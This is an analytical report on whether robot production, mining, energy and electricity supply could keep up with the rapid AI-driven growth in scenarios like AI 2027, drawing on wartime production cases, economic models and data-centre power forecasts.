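The table also shows that the number of robots means little unless we know what the robots can do. The world already makes about 50 million drones, vacuum cleaners and other robots a year, four times the 12 million a year that *AI 2027* depicts for the end of 2028. The scenario's figure is remarkable only if many of its robots are humanoids or other machines that can do a worker's job.

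### What sudden demand did in past cases

To estimate how much a surge in demand would speed up production, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. The last column below is calculated from the growth after the shock.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
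| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5.4 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, and they apply the same range to robots. Quadruped output now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, which they round to a doubling every five to eight months. Output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

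They then give an example in which the shock comes at the end of 2027. They expect humanoid makers to be producing 200,000 robots a year by then, when the doubling time has lengthened to nine months. Three years of faster growth would bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The top of that range looks too high because it requires humanoid output to grow more than fivefold every year for three years, faster than anything in the table. Even at the pace of American synthetic rubber, output of 200,000 would reach only about 20 million. The problem lies in multiplying growth factors. Rubber and American tanks reached almost the same growth rate, but rubber started from no growth, so its growth factor rose to 4.65 times its earlier value, while the tanks' rose to 1.7 times. Products that are already growing quickly, as humanoids are, probably have less room to accelerate.

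The American wartime programmes doubled output faster than once a year, which supports the scenarios. But they were small enough, compared with the whole economy, for the government to take factories, metal and workers from civilian production. Robot makers could draw on the rest of the economy in the same way while their industry is small. An economy that is doubling as a whole has nothing outside itself to draw on, so the wartime record is a much better guide to the first few years than to later ones.

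Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A machine that could replace most manual labour would attract more money than any product in the table, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Speed also depends on the product. Even with enormous government spending, American companies needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Ukrainian drone makers began in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year. (The modest growth for drones in the table presumably reflects a much larger world total.) Humanoids are far harder to make in a workshop than drones.

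### How long factories take and how much space they need

A robot factory is useful only after its owners have installed and tested the equipment and taught people to run it. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the time at six to nine months in China if money is no constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12, and at two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is faster than building a new one. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

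Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility makes a few hundred humanoids a year. Agility's target is 10,000 a year, and Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of this. That is about 0.09 humanoids per square foot, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car factory. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 of Tesla's largest factories. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

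A newer plant has a slightly lower announced output per square foot. UBTECH opened a factory in September 2026 with an announced capacity of just over 10,000 humanoids a year on 14,000 square metres, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026). That is 0.07 robots a year per square foot, which would raise the floor space required to about 150 million square feet. But the factory can reportedly finish a robot every ten minutes, so it could make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, or one shift a day. Running it around the clock could multiply its output several times if enough parts arrived.

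Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how many humanoid robots the world's car factories could make, and the estimate is much lower when based on floor space than on weight. The world makes 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories turned out half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make nearly a billion a year, which Todd thinks might be possible in under five years. But if a humanoid takes up as much factory floor as a car, the same factories could make only about 80 million a year. Weight is probably the worse guide, because a humanoid has many more joints, motors and sensors per kilogram than a car. One reader told Todd that the bottleneck is usually suppliers and very rarely assembly plants. The reader added that car makers work to loose tolerances, whereas workers still build machines with many precise joints by hand and have to calibrate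 each one.

### Reducers and the parts behind them

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each component by the number a fairly simple humanoid uses. Manufacturers make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year. These suit heavily loaded joints such as hips, and a humanoid uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids. Manufacturers also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. A humanoid uses four, so these would also be enough for 500,000. The 12 million strain wave reducers made each year, which fit into wrists and other tight spaces, would be enough for a million.

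This count assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, but makers of industrial arms also want them, so the real limit is lower. Even so, reducers do not limit humanoid production yet. This year's likely output of 54,000 humanoids is about a ninth of the limit, and if output kept doubling every seven months, makers would reach it during 2028.

More reducers would help only until something else ran short. By the same method, present output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Planetary roller screws would run out at 1.5 million, ball screws at 2.5 million and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière think these figures are probably too low, because makers publish little about what they produce. Still, only about three doublings separate the lowest limit from the highest, so an industry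 that doubled every year would soon have to expand the supply of all these parts at once. (The magnets in the motors depend on rare earths, a separate problem.)

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But many of the first jobs, such as moving boxes, don't need such hands, and better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. Chloe Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, finds that competition has made robot hands much cheaper but has lowered the price of high-precision parts less.

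Reducer production can still be scaled up. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of computer chips, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Based on current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Over three years, that would be two- to threefold growth a year, similar to the growth in American fighter plane production.

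Recent sales are closer to the slower path. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts the Chinese market for harmonic (strain wave) reducers at 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 and 4.8 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, 26% a year, sales would double in three years. If prices are falling, the number of reducers may be rising faster than sales, but humanoid output has more than tripled in the same year.

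### A million robots a month by the end of 2028

Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière find 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if the shock comes at the end of 2027. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simpler robots. Production of machines that need fewer small reducers could grow further. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million, and they consider 100 to 200 million drones achievable.

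*AI 2027* reaches production of 12 million robots a year at the end of 2028, two years sooner. In Epoch AI's example, makers spend much of 2028 building capacity. If all the robots in *AI 2027* were humanoids, the scenario would need 24 times the present supply of reducers. The shortfall would be smaller if most of them were vehicles and specialised factory machines, which the slowdown ending includes in its total.

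Denain and Rivière do not model superintelligent management, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. The AI Futures Project could answer that these are the two things that make its scenario fast. Denain and Rivière accept that capable robots would shorten their timelines by helping to build factories and make components, but only after the first few waves of production.

They are probably right that robot labour would matter little at first. If at most 120,000 people can run factories that make 10 million humanoids a year, a shortage of workers isn't limiting those factories. Robots are also still far outnumbered by workers in factories generally. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* cites 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024.

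Better management could matter much sooner. The slowdown ending leaves only February to mid-2028 for converting car plants. An ordinary American conversion takes six to ten months, so it would finish between August and December. The AI Futures Project assumes a fivefold speed-up, which would shorten the conversion to five to nine weeks and fit the story's timeline. Todd similarly guesses that superintelligence would make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. A commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a LessWrong discussion of his article, goes further and expects a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter cites the rocket company SpaceX, which seems to work about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, although both need the same kinds of parts and permits.

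That comparison shows that good management can speed up heavy industry, but a converted car plant still cannot make robots without reducers. Superintelligent engineers might design robots that need fewer reducers, or teach many more companies to make them. Expanding supply 24-fold in a year would still require building new gear factories and the machine tools to equip them, and nothing in the wartime record comes close to that. The scenario's pace therefore seems to depend more on redesigning the robots than on converting car plants quickly.

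### From a working prototype to 100 million robots

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether there are any useful humanoid robots yet to scale up. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks no current humanoid has good enough hands, is reliable enough or is cheap enough to repair. Once one is, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion of them. He gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well six years before the conversation, and the company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

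Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand and that poor software is the main reason they are not useful. If that is right, better AI could make existing designs valuable almost at once, and forecasters could extrapolate production as they do for solar panels and batteries. She also doubts that humanoids are the only route, since a superintelligence might develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI could sustain and expand itself without people. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years.

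They disagree less about growth rates than about when to start counting the years. Lee starts on the day someone builds a good enough prototype, and he agrees that growth becomes fairly predictable once it has started. Going from 54,000 robots a year to 100 million takes about 11 doublings, so even his 10 to 20 years would mean doubling every 11 to 22 months. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) lends him some support. In it, AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, describes building a prototype, designing for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance as "entirely separate challenges".

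Lee's point about repairs also applies to the supply of parts. If the reducers in a robot wore out after a year of hard use, keeping a million robots at work would take as many reducers each year as building a million new ones. A fleet could then stop growing even while factories ran at full capacity. Cotra's argument about software doesn't resolve this problem, although careful control of the robots might reduce the wear.

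Lee accepts that AI could run the economy by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything. This resembles the opening stage of *AI 2027*, so his timeline is a stronger objection to the later stages, when robots do nearly all the work. He also says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Humanoid output has more than tripled in 2026, but this is still weak evidence against him because fewer than one in five of the robots are going to factories and warehouses.

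## The case that scarce inputs hold growth down

Reducer makers could expand several-fold within a few years because other factories can equip new gear plants. Energy, land, ore and permits to dig are harder to multiply, and the most sceptical view of the robot economy is based on that difficulty. On this view, growth would be limited even if robots became as cheap and capable as the optimists expect. Everyone who owned robots would need electricity to run them, metal to build more and sites to put them on, and would have to bid for a limited supply. Power, ore and land would become very expensive even as robot work became cheap. Output would grow only about as fast as the supply of the scarcest input.

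### Free labour and a slow input

Whether scarce inputs hold growth down depends on how easily producers can replace them with other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so a robot without electricity produces nothing. At one, each input keeps the same share of total costs however scarce it becomes. Below one, the inputs are complements, and spending shifts towards the scarce input as the other becomes abundant.

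Suppose robots double the supply of labour every year, so that it soon becomes almost free, while the supply of energy and materials grows by 3% a year. The example is invented, but 3% is also the present growth rate of electricity according to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. Let *L* and *E* be the two supplies relative to today's, and *s* the share of costs that goes to energy and materials at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, output relative to today's is

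*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *s*)/*L* + *s*/*E*).

| Output relative to today | After 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Elasticity 0.5, energy and materials half of costs | 1.36 | 1.92 | 2.24 | 2.68 |
| Elasticity 0.5, energy and materials a tenth of costs | 1.83 | 4.90 | 8.74 | 13.3 |

In the middle row, labour grows a thousandfold in ten years, but output less than triples. By the end of the decade, the economy is growing at just over 3% a year, energy and materials cost four times as much as at the start, and their owners receive nearly all income.

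The bottom row is probably closer to today's economy, where energy and raw materials are a fairly small part of total costs. Output nearly doubles in the first year, then slows as it approaches ten times the supply of energy and materials. So even if the sceptics are right about complements, the robot economy could grow extremely fast for a few years before the scarce input stopped that growth.

### What the economists' models cover

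The best-developed version of the argument is by two Stanford economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Every task is essential, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.3, so the slowest-improving tasks, or "weak links", limit the whole. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, output would rise by a factor of

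(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti suppose that this happens to half of all paid work, or a third of GDP, which roughly represents everything people do at a computer. Output would rise by only 18%.

To fit the model to history, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. Most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks. If automation had stopped spreading in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, puts growth at 13% a year by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer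 industry.

But the scarce input in this model is human labour. The model contains no ore, land or energy, and investors can add machines without limit. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes, and in the computer-industry version incomes become infinite before 2060. Jones and Tonetti therefore give a reason to doubt that full automation will come soon, but they don't show that resources would restrain a fully automated economy.

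Their formula works for any scarce input, though. If energy and materials are a tenth of costs and everything else becomes unlimited, output could rise 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3, tenfold with 0.5 and a thousandfold with 0.75. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the elasticity, and the value of 0.3 is for tasks in general, not for the use of copper or electricity.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottleneck. That objection seems at least as strong for materials, since engineers can see from a high copper price that copper is the input to economise on. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots would remove the human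 weak links around 2030. Its author still expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain.

The 69 leading economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were more cautious. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, or one doubling every twenty years. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. They cited limits on energy, chips, commodities and construction times, but also slow adoption, ageing populations and political instability. Resources were therefore only one of their reasons for doubting explosive growth, and the published summary contains no calculation of how much resources would limit it.

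### The evidence from energy and mining

Vaclav Smil, who has studied energy systems for more than sixty years, bases his scepticism on how slowly physical technologies have improved. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he writes that the number of components on a chip grew by about 46% a year, while most technologies that supply energy, materials and transport improved by 1.5 to 3% a year. Steelmakers, for example, took sixty years to cut the energy needed to make a tonne of steel from about 50 gigajoules to less than 20.

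At these rates of 1.5 to 3% a year, engineers need 23 to 46 years to halve the energy or material in a product. Superintelligent engineers might be far quicker, but they would have to improve designs more than twenty times as fast as the historical rate to keep up with an economy that doubled every year. The rates do not cap output, though, because a country can build more power plants without improving them.

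Smil also argues, in Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, that the world's energy system is so large that changing it will take decades. So far, wind and solar have added to fossil fuels without replacing them. Yet he sees no global shortage of energy, and he points out that China imported all the oil and gas that its rise required. He says China builds nuclear plants quickly because its government is authoritarian, while regulators, courts and local opposition slow construction in the West. Part of the delay is therefore political, and the special economic zones in *AI 2027* are meant to remove such delays. But even China's economy grew at about a tenth of the rate that the scenarios require.

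Geologists have better evidence of delay in opening mines. Bazilian and Simon (2026), in *Global copper demand outstrips supply, threatening electrification and industrial growth*, find plenty of copper in the ground but report that a new mine can take 20 to 30 years to open. Even with faster permits, more recycling and smoother mining, demand in their model outgrew supply by 2050 under ordinary economic development. They blame permits, a shortage of workers and returns too low for the risk. In an earlier study by Simon and two colleagues, summarised in University of Michigan's *Can we mine enough copper to develop the world?*, the price of copper had to more than double before companies would invest in enough new mines.

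A robot economy would remove some of these obstacles, because it would have plenty of workers and soaring demand would raise the price. But legal appeals would remain unless governments changed the rules, and someone would still have to drill and test each deposit.

Philibert and Arndt (2025), in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*, are more optimistic. Known reserves and resources have kept growing, and they expect only a small fall in ore grade, the share of the rock that is metal. Besides the concentration of mining and refining in a few countries, the main risk they see is that mining will expand too slowly. Geologists who disagree about the outlook for copper thus agree that time is a bigger problem than the amount of metal. However, Philibert and Arndt are considering demand that doubles by 2050, so their optimism does not apply if demand doubles every year.

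They also describe metals whose supply rises little when their price does. Most selenium and tellurium comes from copper mines, and nearly all cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines. Miners will not dig much more copper just because tellurium has become expensive, so the supply of these by-products depends on demand for the main metal.

### The exchange over raw materials

When Forethought published Davidson and Hadshar's estimate on LessWrong, a reader objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials to make more factories. The reader argued that demand for large amounts of these inputs would send their prices soaring, along with the cost of land and capital, and that the estimate's doubling times would then be meaningless. The reader added that labour was the cheap and plentiful input for most of the past thousand years, so a return to cheap labour and expensive land would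 not be extraordinary.

Davidson replied that his estimate already includes resource costs, because the capital that has to produce its own value would include mining equipment. He agreed that material prices would rise as deposits ran down, but asked why rising prices should outweigh innovation more often than in the past. He also said a longer study of raw materials would be useful.

Davidson's reply answers the claim that expensive materials must stop growth, since the economy could devote more of its capital to mining. Binder's results support his reply better than Davidson's own figures, which cover manufacturing but not mining.

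The reply does not settle the questions of delay and depletion. The reader answered that miners typically spend more than a decade on exploration and feasibility studies, then 1.8 years on planning and permits and 2.6 years on construction. Davidson asked how much of this was bureaucracy, and how fast the work could go if it ran day and night with ten times the money. He also argued that a three-year construction time need not prevent yearly doubling, because builders could multiply the number of mines by eight in each three-year cycle.

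That is correct, but it requires seven mines under construction for every one in operation. If planning and construction took the full 4.4 years, the ratio would be about twenty to one, and with a lead time of twenty years it would be about a million to one. The economy could afford seven, because copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need so little capital in Binder's model that seven times as many would add less than 2% to the economy's total capital. However, companies would have to start digging years before the demand existed and trust that it was coming. Delay is therefore most dangerous in the first few years, when the operating mines are those that investors planned for a slowly growing world.

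Depletion becomes important later. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the time until a resource runs out is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate of its use. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity from 3% to 15% a year. A fuel that would last a thousand years at today's rate of use would last about 114 years if use grew at a continuous 3%, 33 years at 15%, and a little over nine if use doubled every year. Supporters of fast growth accept that such a limit exists, and the disagreement is about how many doublings come before it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, treats scarce natural resources as what would eventually stop industry from expanding itself.

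### An earlier attempt to weigh the bottlenecks

Two years before the exchange with Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* whether land, energy or slow investment would keep the world economy from growing by 30% a year after automation.

They began with a rough historical estimate. Economic growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, population growth. Using a standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events, they got a 40% probability of another bottleneck before growth sped up tenfold. This estimate is weak because it rests on only one past case.

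They estimated that the sunlight reaching Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They concluded that output could grow at least a hundredfold even without greater efficiency. As for investment, China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% in single years, so 30% a year did not seem far-fetched to them. They judged it "unlikely" that such bottlenecks would block explosive growth, but did not rule it out.

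Their test is much easier to pass than the one the scenarios pose. Growth of 30% a year would use up a hundredfold margin in about eighteen years, and yearly doubling would use it up in less than seven. The supply of sunlight and land is also a poor guide to how quickly anyone can build solar farms and mines.

Complementarity between inputs weakens another part of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. They calculate that explosive growth remains possible if doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate raises output by at least about 60%, because research makes up the difference. That condition seems easy to meet while energy and materials are a tenth of costs. In the bottom row of the table above, however, their share passes a third during the third year, and doubling everything else then no longer raises output enough. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that strong complementarity could matter,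 but they don't estimate it.

### The factual questions that divide the three views

- How fast can builders add power? Smil expects large changes to take decades, while the yearly doubling in the scenarios requires power supply to grow nearly as fast as the factories, unless each factory uses much less of it.
- Does ore become much more expensive to mine? Going by Binder's results, the rise in cost would have to be enormous to support the sceptics.
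- How far does substitution go? With energy and materials at a tenth of costs, an elasticity of 0.3 would stop growth before the second doubling, whereas 0.75 would allow about ten. Epoch AI's limit on humanoids depends on a similar question, whether engineers can design robots with fewer reducers.
- How short can lead times become? A robot factory in China can open in under a year, while a copper mine can take up to thirty. If robots and new rules cut the time for a mine to two or three years, mines could keep up with yearly doubling after a slow start.

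## Electricity for AI data centres and the growth of US generation

AI companies already need to know how fast builders can add power. The superintelligences in the scenarios run on chips that use a lot of electricity, so demand for power rises before the first robot factory opens. Two detailed forecasts of that demand, from 2024 and 2025, are now old enough to check.

### Two forecasts and the results so far

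Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the bolder forecast in June 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He assumed that the computing used to train the largest AI models would keep growing about 3.2-fold a year, and that each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 would need 1 kilowatt, including cooling and networking. On those assumptions, the largest training cluster's power demand rises tenfold every two years.

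| Year | Forecast for the largest cluster | Share of 2026 US generation, if run continuously | Largest actual or planned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 GW | 0.02% | 0.24 GW |
| 2026 | 1 GW | 0.2% | 1.25 GW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 2% | 2.3 GW |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 20% | 2.3 GW so far |

The last column gives estimates by Epoch AI, which tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. These estimates cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%.

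Aschenbrenner's forecast that the largest AI data centre in 2026 would have 1 GW of power and 1 million H100-equivalents was about right. At the end of November, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 MW and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked an Amazon site in Indiana first, at 1,037 MW. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two sites is less certain than their rough size.

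Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 looks much too high for any single site. The largest one under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of that year. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 10 GW in 2029 and 100 GW in early 2032. But growth from Colossus 2 to the Wisconsin site by May 2028 would be slower, with a doubling time of about 21 months. An earlier Epoch study, quoted by Human Progress, found yearly doubling and projected 9 GW for 2030, less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's figure for that year.

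The power capacity of single sites may be the wrong measure, though. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that companies will spread large workloads over several data centres because power is easier to find that way. A company could then train a model on 10 GW of chips without owning a 10 GW site.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, forecasts that AI data centres worldwide will need 29 GW of power at the end of 2026 and about 60 GW at the end of 2027. Of that 60 GW, 50 GW would be in the United States and 10 GW would serve the leading company. Dean gives these as about 3.5% and 0.8% of American generating capacity. If the chips run continuously, they would use 10% and 2% of the electricity that American plants actually generate.

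This forecast has been fairly accurate so far. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch's data, the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, close to the roughly 22 million on Dean's path for that date. By late November, the 99 sites on Epoch's list had a capacity of 20.4 GW including cooling. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that Epoch's sites covered only about 27% of the world's AI computing in July. Even if the list, which has since grown, now covers 70%, the world total is 29 GW, which matches Dean's number. That total is also close to Aschenbrenner's estimate that AI worldwide would use the equivalent of 5% of American electricity in 2026. He estimated 20% for 2028 and 100% for 2030.

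Goldman Sachs counts 6.4 GW of new American data-centre capacity in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, with 13.6 GW scheduled for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. That makes 65 GW in four years, more than half of it in 2027, and would be more than enough for Dean's 50 GW if most of it is for AI. However, *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) forecasts that only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time. If 55% of the 2026 and 2027 additions opened on time, the four-year total would be 42 GW.

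### Forecasts of American demand to 2030

In the standard government-funded estimate, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 6.7 to 12% in 2028 (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI data center map*, 2026). The Power Bill gives the same estimates in terawatt-hours. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) projects 9 to 17% for 2030 (Marshall, *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, 2026). S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* (2026) projects that demand will double between 2025 and 2030. The table converts these estimates to common units, applying EPRI's percentages to 2026 generation.

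| Estimate | Year | TWh a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 2023 | 176 | 20 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | 272 | 31 GW |
| S&P Global | 2025 | 366 | 42 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 | 578 | 66 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | 2028 | 325–580 | 37–66 GW |
| EPRI | 2030 | 395–746 | 45–85 GW |
| S&P Global | 2030 | 728 | 83 GW |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by a third even though that year is over, so small differences between the forecasts mean little. All the forecasts are far below Aschenbrenner's figure for 2030, which would be about 4,250 TWh worldwide. However, forecasters have tended to revise upwards. EPRI's new estimates are about 60% higher than those it made two years earlier. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that demand after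 2030 could be higher than expected.

AI's power needs also depend on how efficient the chips are. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI to a model of the energy system, calculating its electricity use as the amount of computing multiplied by the electricity per computation. With efficiency fixed, American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. With rapid efficiency gains, demand falls so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible. Electricity prices change demand by no more than 5% in the model. Income has a much larger effect, with a 1% rise increasing demand for computing by 2.5% in the baseline.

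If that ratio held in an economy that doubled in a year, demand for computing would rise 5.7-fold. Chips have become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, so the electricity for AI would still rise more than fourfold. The model was not designed for such fast growth, so this figure is only rough, but it suggests that efficiency gains at their historical pace would offset little of the demand from a robot economy.

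### American generation since 1950

Americans used about 14 times as much electricity in 2022 as in 1950, according to Contrary Research's *The Birth of the Decentralized Energy Grid*, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. Growth has varied greatly across three periods and recently recovered. In the table, the generation figures for 1950, 1970 and 2005 are rounded from the historical statistics of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The 2023 figure is also the EIA's, as repeated by Dynamics Lab, and the 2026 figure is an EIA forecast reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026).

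| Period | Generation at start and end | Growth per year | Average yearly addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 330 to 1,540 TWh | 8% | 60 TWh |
| 1970–2005 | 1,540 to 4,060 TWh | 2.8% | 72 TWh |
| 2005–2023 | 4,060 to 4,180 TWh | 0.2% | 7 TWh |
| 2023–2026 | 4,180 to 4,390 TWh | 1.7% | 70 TWh |

US generation doubled every nine years in the post-war decades, the fastest sustained growth in the table but still nine times slower than the scenarios require. It almost stopped growing after 2005, as more efficient lighting and appliances offset population growth. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits data centres with ending a six-decade decline in demand growth. American utilities now add about as many terawatt-hours a year as they did in the late twentieth century, but the total is much larger, so the percentage growth is lower.

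Growth in 2026 alone is faster, at 2.7% or about 115 TWh. The EIA expects it to slow to 1.2% in 2027, or about 53 TWh. This is hard to reconcile with Goldman Sachs's forecast that average data-centre demand will rise from 41 to 66 GW that year, an increase of about 220 TWh. On-site power plants might explain part of the gap if the EIA's total leaves them out, but more probably one of the forecasts is badly wrong. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that the EIA expects only 2.8% growth in 2027 for the whole commercial sector, which includes data centres.

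China's electricity use rose by about 630 TWh in 2024 and 500 TWh in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. Each increase was more than four times America's in 2026. China's use is growing by 5 to 7% a year, a rate that doubles it every 10 to 14 years. Growth was faster between 2000 and 2010, when China's generation roughly tripled, but even then a doubling took about six years.

These numbers give a sense of what the forecast clusters would require if they ran continuously.

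| | 10 GW cluster | 100 GW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 87.6 TWh | 876 TWh |
| Years of US growth at the 2023–2026 average | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Years of US growth at the 2026 rate | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Years of Chinese growth at the 2025 rate | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The real figures would be somewhat lower, because Epoch finds that data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity. Even so, a 10 GW cluster by 2028 would take most of a year's growth in US generation, and a 100 GW cluster by 2030 would require generation to grow at several times its present rate, before counting new demand from other users.

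New capacity is growing faster than generation. Developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Much of this is solar, wind and batteries, which supply less electricity on average than their rated capacity. A reader's comment on the blog Apricitas puts the 2025 additions at 43.4 GW of solar panels, 24 GW of batteries and 11.8 GW of wind turbines. At capacity factors of 25% for solar and 35% for wind, those 79 GW deliver an average of only 15 GW, since batteries generate nothing, and any closures of old plants reduce the net gain further.

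### Between the power plant and the data centre

A developer who wants a large amount of power from the grid first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility checks whether its lines and substations can carry the load and whether enough power plants will be running. It may then have to buy transformers, which lower the voltage of long-distance lines to a level the site can use, and circuit breakers, which cut the current when something fails. Sometimes it also needs new transmission lines. The data centre can be finished long before the connection is ready.

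*US grid constraints*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a typical case. A utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027, then says it can't deliver until 2029 because transformers, breakers or network upgrades won't be available sooner. Developers increasingly have to put down large deposits or promise to pay for the power whether or not they use it.

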